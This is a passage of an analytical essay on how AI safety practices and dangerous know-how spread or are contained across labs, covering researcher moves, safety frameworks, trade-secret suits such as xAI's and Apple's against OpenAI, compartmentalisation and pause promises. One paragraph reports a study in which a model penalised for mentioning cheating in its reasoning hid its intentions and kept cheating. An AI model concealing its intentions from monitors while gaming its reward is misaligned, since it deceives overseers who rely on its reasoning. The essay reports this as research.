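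By the end of the month Leike was at Anthropic with a new team and, in Lazzaro's view, almost the same job. He listed three subjects for the team: scalable oversight (helping people check work that is too hard for them to judge unaided), weak-to-strong generalisation (studying whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one), and using AI to do alignment research.

Anthropic could have learned about these ideas without hiring Leike. It had published its own work on scalable oversight in 2022, and OpenAI's team had released its main weak-to-strong experiment, with code, in December 2023. Leike brought a sense of which experiments were worth doing next and a reputation that would attract others, and Anthropic gave him staff and computing power. Because OpenAI closed his old team, the programme mostly moved to Anthropic instead of continuing at both labs.

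John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also went to Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment. By February 2025, after about six months there, he was leaving for Thinking Machines Lab (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*). Six months is long enough to learn what a lab is working on, but the patent studies suggest that only his closest colleagues would have learned much from him.

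Dylan Scandinaro moved in the other direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI had reassigned its previous head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024. According to Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*, the company advertised the job in December 2025 with base pay of up to $555,000. Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that Scandinaro would fill it, calling him "by far the best candidate".

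Less than six months later, OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI denies this. It is undisputed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that senior staff in existing teams now have separate responsibility for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Either way, experience of how Anthropic organised its risk testing would be less useful at a company that had decided to organise the work differently.

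### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a published policy on how a company will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a test finds one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, these and other companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had done so by then.

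This idea spread mainly through public documents and political pressure, though people also helped. METR, a research group that grew out of Christiano's non-profit, promoted such policies from the start. But most of the twelve companies had little need to hire anyone from Anthropic to write a framework, because they could read the one Anthropic had published.

Two laws have since added to the pressure. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

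The frameworks were scored on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. The table's last column divides the median by the best available score to show roughly how much of what the leaders promise has reached a typical company.

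| Part of the framework | Best available score | Median score | Median as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 27% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% | 39% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% | 44% |

Companies lag furthest behind the best in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Ignorance can't easily explain this, because a company needs no tacit knowledge to write that an executive is responsible for risk or that internal auditors will check the safety work, and other industries have done both for decades. Yet only Anthropic describes such an executive role in detail, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. Risk analysis is more technical, and even the best commitments on it are weak. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

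These scores are based on labs' documents and don't measure their conduct. One lab may have careful routines that it has never written down, and another may have copied good wording that nobody follows. The criteria also reflect SaferAI's view of what a framework should contain, and scoring involves judgement. The comparison is still useful because a company that won't promise something in public probably hasn't given anyone the power to insist on it.

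### Authority, staff and computing time

Suppose an evaluator joins a new lab and wants to introduce her old lab's rule that no model goes on sale until it has passed her test. She might have a version of the test working within weeks, and she can teach it to her colleagues. But only the new lab's management can give her what she needs to run it properly on every new model and enforce the rule: computing time that the product teams also want, colleagues who can tell a real danger from a faulty result, and someone senior who will delay a launch if the model fails.

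Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't specify who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

A practice can even lapse while the people who know it stay. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved all seven members to other jobs. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the preparedness reorganisation either. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also merged safety with research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Such changes could improve safety if they involve specialists earlier in a model's development, but they could also leave nobody with both a full view of the risks and the standing to object. Outsiders cannot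 easily tell which has happened.

The founders of Anthropic avoided the problem by starting a company where they could set the rules. This may be the surest way for departing staff to take a practice with them, but it also adds another competitor. A law can help a practice take hold at an existing lab. An evaluator has a stronger argument if her company could be fined for ignoring its own framework than if she can only say that her old lab did things differently.

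Commercial value also affects whether safety methods spread. Labs had a strong incentive to adopt training with human feedback because it made chatbots easier to sell. They have less incentive to adopt a rule that can stop a launch.

### Are safety researchers gathering in a few labs?

Some observers worry that the researchers who care most about AI risk are leaving labs they distrust for the few they trust. The labs they leave would have fewer people able to spot dangers or argue for caution. Lazzaro (2024) wrote that Anthropic benefited most from such moves. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that another senior member of OpenAI's safety and policy staff had left, after several former employees had moved to Anthropic.

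Testing this requires comparing safety researchers' moves with those of other engineers. SignalFire found that engineers in general were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Of the four moves by safety staff between the two labs described above, three were to Anthropic (Leike, Schulman and Vallone) and one was to OpenAI (Scandinaro). Four moves that made the news are a tiny and biased sample, but they give no sign that safety researchers favour Anthropic more strongly than other engineers do. Anthropic has been growing so fast that it would have gained safety researchers even if they had chosen employers for the same reasons as everyone else.

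It is also unclear whether the labs they left are short of such people. OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members at the end of 2020, and Hilton estimates that about 30 people there were doing alignment research less than two years later. The two figures don't cover exactly the same work, but OpenAI evidently rebuilt. Journalists rarely notice when a lab hires ten junior researchers, though they do report when a head of safety resigns.

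The shortage may be worse at companies that never employed many safety specialists and so don't make the news by losing them. A proper test would need yearly counts of safety staff at every lab, which no lab publishes. The public evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Anthropic has attracted several senior people from OpenAI. That could still matter, because senior people are the most able to get a safety practice adopted.

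### Sharing on purpose

Labs can also exchange safety know-how without anyone changing jobs. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement to share information. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how this works are public, so outsiders can't judge whether the members have shared anything important.

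In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models often avoided making up facts by declining to answer, on as many as 70% of the questions in one test. Each lab learned about weaknesses in its own models and saw what its rival thought worth testing. But the exchange was a better way to share findings than methods, because a lab can test a competitor's model without handing over the tests.

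Felstead lists deeper forms of cooperation, including reporting accidents to each other, pooling computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. American competition law could impede some of these, because a joint pause looks like an agreement to restrict output and detailed technical exchanges might reveal commercially sensitive plans. Until 2024 the government had general guidelines on when competitors may work together. That year Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what AI companies may do together for safety. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage useful cooperation. A lab that would rather not share may also use that fear as an excuse.

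Competition law makes it easier for a lab to acquire safety knowledge by hiring a rival's staff than by asking the rival for it. A lab that recruits a rival's evaluator makes no agreement with the rival, so it can gain some of her know-how without asking a competition lawyer whether the two companies may cooperate.

Employees who share information on their own initiative take a bigger risk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Whatever the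 merits of the case, the firings give other researchers a reason to be careful about informal exchanges, even with groups that don't compete with their employer.

Publication avoids most of these difficulties if the lab agrees to it. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was cheating less. Publishing the finding made it available to every rival lab at once. An engineer who had worked on the experiment could have warned a new employer, but in the earlier example job moves had only a one in 850 chance of taking a method to all five rivals within a year.

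A lab can know about a mistake and still make it. For example, it could decide never to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but do so by accident if an engineer applied a penalty to the wrong part of the model's output. To guard against this, a lab also needs someone who checks the settings of each training run and has the authority to stop it.

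## What trade secrecy can contain

A California lab can't stop a researcher from joining a rival, but it can sue if she takes its secrets with her. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are turning to such suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual property rights protect AI technology poorly. So far, their outcomes have depended mostly on whether the company could show that somebody copied files.

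### Why xAI lost to OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight people left Elon Musk's company xAI for OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI that September, alleging that OpenAI had hired them to get the secrets behind xAI's chatbot Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). She let xAI revise its complaint, then permanently dismissed the revised version on 15 June.

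The new version focused on a job interview. xAI alleged that OpenAI pursued Xuechen Li, a senior engineer, because he was responsible for a part of Grok 4's training where OpenAI was behind. According to xAI, OpenAI asked him to present a past project to its own specialists in the same subject, and his slides covered which training recipes had worked best and what problems xAI had run into.

In the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejects the idea that asking a candidate about past work amounts to encouraging him to reveal secrets. Interviewers routinely ask such questions, and if that were grounds for a lawsuit, almost any employer could be sued.

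xAI also argued that the interviewers must have known they were hearing secrets, since the first slide was marked "confidential material". Lin pointed out that Li might have used the slides only as notes. If he did show the first one, the interviewers could have thought the label referred to his agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment process private. Even if they had known, she held, hearing a secret is not enough. Federal law forbids a company to acquire, disclose or use a trade secret improperly, and courts take "acquire" to mean doing something to get it.

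Lin was deciding whether xAI would have a case if its allegations were true, so she did not find that Li had revealed anything. But her reasoning leaves a large gap in a lab's protection. A candidate who describes which experiments failed can save a competitor months of work, even if it never hires him. The competitor is probably safe from a lawsuit as long as it asks ordinary questions, has no reason to think the answers are trade secrets, and does not later use them knowingly.

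xAI had asked for a six-month pause so it could look for evidence in its separate case against Li. Lin refused, because a company has to investigate before it sues. That is hard for an AI lab, which can search its own logs for copied files but can't see what a competitor did with them.

### Two engineers accused of copying files

The case against Li himself went differently. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, accused him of breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, unauthorised computer access and fraud. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025), xAI alleged that he took its secrets in July, around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold $7 million of xAI stock. xAI said he had uploaded its entire code base to a personal account.

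Five days after the complaint, Lin issued the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from doing any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. The order was due to expire after five weeks unless the court or the parties extended it.

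For those weeks, the order worked much like a non-compete, which the state bans. But it applied to only one person, and Lin based it on evidence about specific files. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that there would be a restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, because federal prosecutors were also investigating him.

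OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that this success later weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used his files. Lin's February ruling still left room for claims against individuals. heise online's *No plausible claim* quotes her as saying that xAI may have misappropriation claims against "a couple of its former employees".

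The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, also depended on copied files. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the US Justice Department, he uploaded more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and was founding another. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

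Prosecutors said Ding pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. Google did not discover the uploads until late 2023, more than a year after they began. Ding's conviction may deter other engineers, but it did not get the information back. Files are the easiest form of know-how to track, yet even a company with excellent security engineers can take a long time to notice that they have been taken.

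### Apple and mass hiring

Apple's suit against OpenAI concerns hardware, but it tests how far a company can go in hiring a competitor's staff. OpenAI is developing consumer devices and has hired many people from Apple. Apple (2026) filed its complaint on 10 July against OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary and two former Apple employees. One was Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who had spent more than 24 years at Apple. The complaint alleges a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level" (quoted in JURIST, *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*, 2026).

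In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California. But if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, he says, "that is a problem for OpenAI".

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple was using a "baseless and pretextual lawsuit" to make up for losing staff (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2026). According to OpenAI, some of the alleged theft was former employees helping Apple colleagues take over their work, at Apple's request. OpenAI also says it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets (OpenAI, *Apple is getting this wrong*, 2026).

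Apple has done much better than xAI did at this early stage. On 13 October the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly, calling Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported that he also said that week he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then offered not to use Apple's proprietary information while the case continued, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). Later in October the judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details of its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). xAI never got that far,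 because a company usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before it can see much of its opponent's internal evidence.

OpenAI has since accused Apple of the same thing. In October it told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. On 27 November it filed counterclaims alleging that Apple took OpenAI's trade secrets, pressured hardware suppliers and discouraged its own workers from joining rival projects, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Supplier Access, Employee and Trade-Secret Claims Against Apple* (2026) reports.

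CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports OpenAI's counterclaim that Apple has made it possible to accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft. At any company where files routinely end up on personal devices, almost everyone who resigns has something that a lawyer could call stolen. The employer could then choose whom to sue, and the threat might keep people from leaving, much as a non-compete does even when it is void. No court has ruled on OpenAI's claim about Apple, which OpenAI has an obvious interest in making.

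A trade secret lawsuit may end without a final judgment. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber and accused a former Waymo engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before he led Uber's self-driving project. Uber settled during the trial in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

### Why memory is so hard to sue over

Earlier California cases show the same distinction between copying and remembering. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name*, a lawyer's commentary on the xAI ruling, compares several of them. In one, an employee filled a folder named "Good Stuff", moved it to his new employer's computer and wiped his old laptop. A jury found him and the new employer liable. In another, an engineer emailed himself confidential documents and lied about it when he left, and the courts restrained him and the company that hired him.

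Employers who suspected a departing employee but had no such evidence often lost badly. One sued former officers over a business that had no product, customers or staff, and had to pay the defendants' legal fees of about $1.6 million. Another lost a bid to a competitor that had hired its employees, sued on the assumption that they had taken its secrets, and had to pay $484,943.

FormFactor tried to sue directly over what a former vice-president remembered. It couldn't show that he had misused anything, so it hired a clinical psychologist to testify that, given how his brain worked, he "cannot do anything but use" what he knew. The judge excluded the testimony as irrelevant and saw it as an attempt to bring back inevitable disclosure, the doctrine that California rejects.

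In principle, a memorised secret has the same protection as a written one, as a California appeals court said in *Morlife v. Perry* in 1997. But misuse is harder to prove when an engineer remembers a number than when they copy a file, which usually leaves a dated record. The shortage of successful lawsuits over memorised secrets therefore doesn't show that people seldom use what they remember from an old job.

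An employer can sometimes prove indirectly that a trade secret was used. Beck Reed Riden describe how the self-driving company WeRide sued a rival founded by its former chief executive. The rival had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after one of WeRide's engineers also left. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed this independently so fast, and the judge granted an injunction.

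That argument would be weak in AI. Open-weight developers already catch up within months without hiring many people from the leading labs, so a rival that catches up as quickly may not have taken any secrets. Outsiders also can't easily tell from a finished model which code or training method went into it. Beck Reed Riden points out that even the people who build these models can't fully explain how they work.

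The risk of a lawsuit probably still makes engineers careful with files, and the chip industry studies suggested that companies borrow less from a firm with a reputation for suing. But lawsuits are least useful against leaks through conversation, which matter most for dangerous insights. For example, an engineer might tell her new team that a certain kind of extra training made a model good at hacking. She hasn't copied anything, and her old lab may never learn of the conversation.

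Labs treat some safety methods as trade secrets. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI said OpenAI had obtained xAI trade secrets that included "proprietary safety tuning protocols". An engineer who rebuilds her old lab's safety training from memory has some legal protection in practice, but only because the lab would struggle to prove what she had done.

### An owner may sell or publish a dangerous secret

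Trade secret law lets the owner of a secret sell it, license it or give it away. A lab that discovered how to make a model much better at breaking into computers could publish the method. It would lose its trade secret, but nobody could sue it under trade secret law for publishing the method.

Dangerous knowledge of this kind is already traded legally. Brokers buy undisclosed software flaws and resell them, mainly to governments. In 2019 one broker, Zerodium, offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything. Export controls and computer crime laws restrict some sales, but they are separate from trade secret law and have different aims.

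American trade secret law does not stop competitors from discovering a secret independently or working it out by studying a product they have bought. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment someone produces it. That person has no right to publish it, even if they work for a private company and have never dealt with the government.

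Trade secret law mostly provides remedies after a leak. A court can award damages for a stolen design and order a rival to delete files, but it can't make the rival's staff forget that a technique works. A lab that wants to contain dangerous know-how therefore has to prevent the leak.

### RAND's 44 ways to lose know-how

RAND, an American research organisation, drew on 20 experts for a 2026 study that identifies 44 routes by which a lab could lose its valuable know-how and describes five levels of protection. The experts rated former employees as a feasible route even for the weakest adversary they considered.

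Getting information from a former employee requires no technical skill. A foreign intelligence service can break into a lab's network, but a small company can usually only invite her to lunch or an interview, or pay her for an hour's consulting. If she is careless or believes that what she knows is no longer sensitive, an hour may be enough for her to reveal an insight that fits in a sentence.

However, a feasible route may rarely be used. In the field experiment, few recruiters gave a competitor their old client's files. RAND's ratings come from the judgement of 20 people rather than a count of incidents, and hardly anyone outside the labs could make such a count. The ratings are a good guide to where a lab has no defence, but not to how often anyone takes advantage of that.

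Labs also have to worry about insiders who haven't left. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. If the charge is true, someone thought those conversations were valuable enough to risk prison.

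The main defence RAND proposes is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge inside the lab so that few people hold all of it. The people who prepare training data don't need to know how the model's reward system works, and the engineers who keep the chips running don't need to know about either. This protects against departing staff better than any contract does, because they can't pass on what they never learned. But as the earlier formula showed, it gains a lab much less time if outsiders are likely to make the same discovery.

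Research suffers when people can't talk to each other. Two teams may repeat the same failed experiment, or one may spend weeks on a bug that another fixed last year. A lab that kept its teams strictly separate on all its work would probably fall behind one that didn't, so it has an incentive to save strict separation for a few secrets. It would then have to recognise a dangerous insight early, before much of the company had heard about it.

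Compartmentalisation can also cause accidents. In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how workers at Oak Ridge, the plant that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs, were storing the material in ways that could have set off a nuclear reaction. The army had not told them what it was for. After a visiting physicist noticed the problem, Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the danger, and Robert Oppenheimer insisted that the staff be told how the physics worked, since they couldn't follow safety rules they didn't understand.

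An AI lab could make the same mistake with its safety testers. If nobody tells them that a model was trained on hacking exercises, they may not think to test it thoroughly for hacking. But testers with full access can also leave for a competitor.

### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to contain dangerous findings. Both have used AI to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. They told the US government about weaknesses they had found and say these pose no immediate threat to the public. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

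The two companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause.

Restricting access is a form of compartmentalisation, and the conditions for it here are about as good as they could be. The labs seem to have recognised the danger early, and they have little commercial reason to use the findings in a product, so they won't reveal them by selling one.

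But the labs have already revealed that there are weaknesses to find, which is the easiest part to pass on. Two competing labs have found some, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too. Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, made roughly this argument against slowing the research, saying that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She favours careful disclosure.

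The researchers who know the details are also free to change jobs, at least in California. If the government took over the work and classified it, they would presumably need security clearances, and disclosing classified information would be a crime even after they changed employers. That would restrict them more than a confidentiality agreement does. It would also give the findings to an agency that both protects and breaks codes.

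IBM once kept comparable know-how secret. In the early 1970s it designed the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 its team knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed theirs to resist it. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the method independently in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained that the company had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA.

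IBM's secret therefore lasted about 16 years, far longer than any secret on record at an AI lab. Few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s, so there was hardly anyone to rediscover it. Many more people study them now, with AI to help. The secrecy also kept IBM's knowledge from other cipher designers. In 1987 Japanese engineers published a cipher called FEAL, which Biham and Shamir's method later broke easily. Its designers might have avoided the weakness if IBM had published what it knew.

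### The argument for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, made the best-known case for much stricter secrecy in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the labs were developing the key methods for building AI more capable than people while protecting them no better than an ordinary start-up would. A better method can improve a model as much as a many times larger computing cluster would, so a country that steals the method avoids paying for the larger cluster. He expected the most important breakthroughs to leak to China within one to two years unless the labs improved their security.

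His argument is partly about safety. A careful lab with a year's lead can spend some months making sure that a powerful model is under control. If a thief has erased that lead, any delay means falling behind, so every lab rushes.

Aschenbrenner pointed to financial trading firms as evidence that secrecy is possible. An employee could ruin such a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the best firms stay ahead for years. The example is a good one because these firms' secrets, like those of AI labs, are easy to explain and hard to prove stolen. But many trading firms pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for a year or more under non-competes, which a Californian lab can't do. Trading firms also don't have to show anyone how their product works.

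Events since 2024 partly support his forecast, since the method behind OpenAI's reasoning models did become available to everyone within the period he gave. But they also weaken the case for his remedy. As far as the public evidence shows, the method spread through a product launch and DeepSeek's own work, which stricter rules for staff would not have prevented.

Lockdown would help most with a dangerous insight that never reaches a product and that outsiders are unlikely to look for. It would need to cover only the few people who know the insight. Aschenbrenner, however, wanted lockdown for the main methods of building better models, and hundreds of people use those methods every day.

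### What secrecy does to defenders and outsiders

People can't fix a weakness they don't know about, and in cryptography they need a long warning. In 2005, Chinese researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method browsers used to check a website's identity. The main browsers did not stop accepting it until 2017. If the researchers had told only a government, most companies would have had no reason to start the change. A lab that finds something similar can privately warn the people who maintain the system and publish later, as software researchers usually do. That approach is slower when thousands of organisations have to act, because they can't all be told without the secret getting out.

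Secrecy can also hide a lab's own failings. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says he shared a document of ideas about safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. Whichever account is right, outside experts can't judge a lab's safety plans without seeing some of them, and the lab decides what counts as confidential.

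Federal trade secret law lets an employee reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. But a lab that trains a model with a dangerous ability, or ignores its own safety test, may not be breaking any law. California's SB-53 fills part of this gap for staff who assess or manage serious risks. Their employer can't forbid or punish a report to the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Neither law protects an engineer who takes her concerns to a newspaper or to a safety researcher at another lab.

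Companies can also use trade secrecy to resist laws that require openness. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI models released since 2022 to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the summary must include whether the developer used synthetic data. The article adds that the law exempts models made solely for cybersecurity, aircraft operations or national defence.

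xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law was too vague and forced it to give up valuable information without compensation, and that this would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports. A lab could reasonably worry about detailed disclosure. Knowing which data a competitor paid for, and how much of it there was, might save a rival some expensive experiments.

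Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* reported on 5 March 2026 that a judge had refused to suspend the law while xAI's case continued. The judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and by July California was asking the appeals court to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

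xAI had the same problem in this case as in its suit against OpenAI. Both times it said that its secrets were in danger, and both times the judge wanted something more specific. If courts keep insisting on that, a company will find it harder to use trade secrecy as a general objection to disclosure. But the ruling is preliminary and concerns only a broad summary of data. A law that required labs to publish the full results of dangerous capability tests would face a stronger objection, because some of those details could help people misuse a model.

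SB-53 lets developers remove parts of their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the complete version for five years. Outside readers still can't tell whether a missing passage contains a commercial training method, instructions that would help an attacker or an embarrassing test result, but state officials can check if they later obtain the complete version.

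## What a safety promise by one lab can achieve

California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework but lets them decide most of what goes into it, so much of what a lab does about severe risks depends on what it chooses to promise. A single-lab safety commitment binds only the lab that makes it. When an engineer takes her know-how to another employer, that employer doesn't take on the old lab's obligations.

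### Testing, withholding and pausing

A promise to follow a safety practice keeps most of its value when staff move, because it protects people from the lab's own models whatever competitors do. Suppose a lab has promised to test every new model for hacking ability before release. If its best tester leaves for a rival, the lab must still run the test, though it may do so less well until it replaces her. The rival gains someone who knows how to test models, but it can ignore her advice.

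The value of a promise to withhold a model or a finding depends heavily on whether the knowledge reaches other labs. The lab can keep a model's weights on its own computers, but this protects hardly anyone once a less careful rival has learned to build a similar model. Withholding a finding is useful only until others discover it or something better replaces it.

If a lab promises to pause, competitors can catch up without learning any of its secrets, because they keep working while it waits. A pause may also drive away engineers who joined the lab to build the most capable models. As in the earlier bidding example, a lab can lose an engineer who prefers a rival, even if it could afford to match the rival's offer.

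Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. He wrote that six weeks was a lot because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he adds that these labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

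Six weeks gives staff little time to leave. The earlier figures for a secret known to 50 people imply a risk of about 16% that departures during the delay would leak it. If the pause doubled the rate of departures, the risk would be 29%. Anthropic may also have given restless engineers other work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post took Amodei's essay to mean that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

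### Shelving a capability for a year

A longer promise leaves much more time for a lab's knowledge to leak or for outsiders to discover it themselves. Suppose a lab discovers how to make a model far better at breaking into computers, and promises not to build such a model for a year. Fifty of its people know how. As before, 10% of them leave for rivals each year, each person who leaves has a 30% chance of putting the knowledge to use, and outsiders make the same discovery once a year on average.

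Leaks and rediscoveries then arrive at a combined rate of 50 × 0.10 × 0.3 + 1, or 2.5 a year. The chance that no rival has the knowledge when the year ends is exp(−2.5), or 8%. But a promise that fails after ten months has still bought ten months, so the average delay is more informative. Counting only the twelve months of the promise, it is

(1 − exp(−2.5)) / 2.5 = 0.37 years

which is 4.4 months. The table changes the assumptions.

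| Assumption | Chance that no rival has it after a year | Average delay within the year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8% | 4.4 months |
| Twice as many people leave | 2% | 2.9 months |
| 5% chance that a leaver's knowledge gets used | 29% | 6.8 months |
| 90% chance that a leaver's knowledge gets used | 0.4% | 2.2 months |
| Outsiders never discover it | 22% | 6.2 months |
| Outsiders discover it 2.8 times a year | 1% | 2.8 months |
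| Only five people know | 32% | 7.1 months |
| Only five people know and outsiders never discover it | 86% | 11.1 months |

With 50 people, the average delay depends most on the assumed chance that a leaver's knowledge gets used. Earlier evidence makes values from 5% to 90% plausible, and across that range the average delay varies between 2.2 and 6.8 months. This chance is also the hardest of the assumed numbers to measure. The 5% figure comes from freelance recruiters who had files to copy, and the 90% figure is a guess for an insight that fits in one sentence.

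If only five people know, how often outsiders make the same discovery matters most. The average delay is 11.1 months if they never make it, but 3.9 months if they make it at a rate of 2.8 times a year, the rate at which open-weight models have been catching up on general tests. That rate is probably too high for a capability the lab doesn't release, because competitors can't copy the answers of a model that nobody sells.

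The people who leave may also differ from those who stay. An engineer who agrees with the decision to shelve the capability might keep it secret after joining a rival, but one who resigns over the decision presumably disagrees with it and is more likely to help her new employer build the same thing. If the promise doubled both the number of departures and the chance that each leads to use of the capability, the average delay would fall to 1.7 months. A lab that wants its promise to last therefore has good reason to persuade the people who know the secret that the capability is dangerous.

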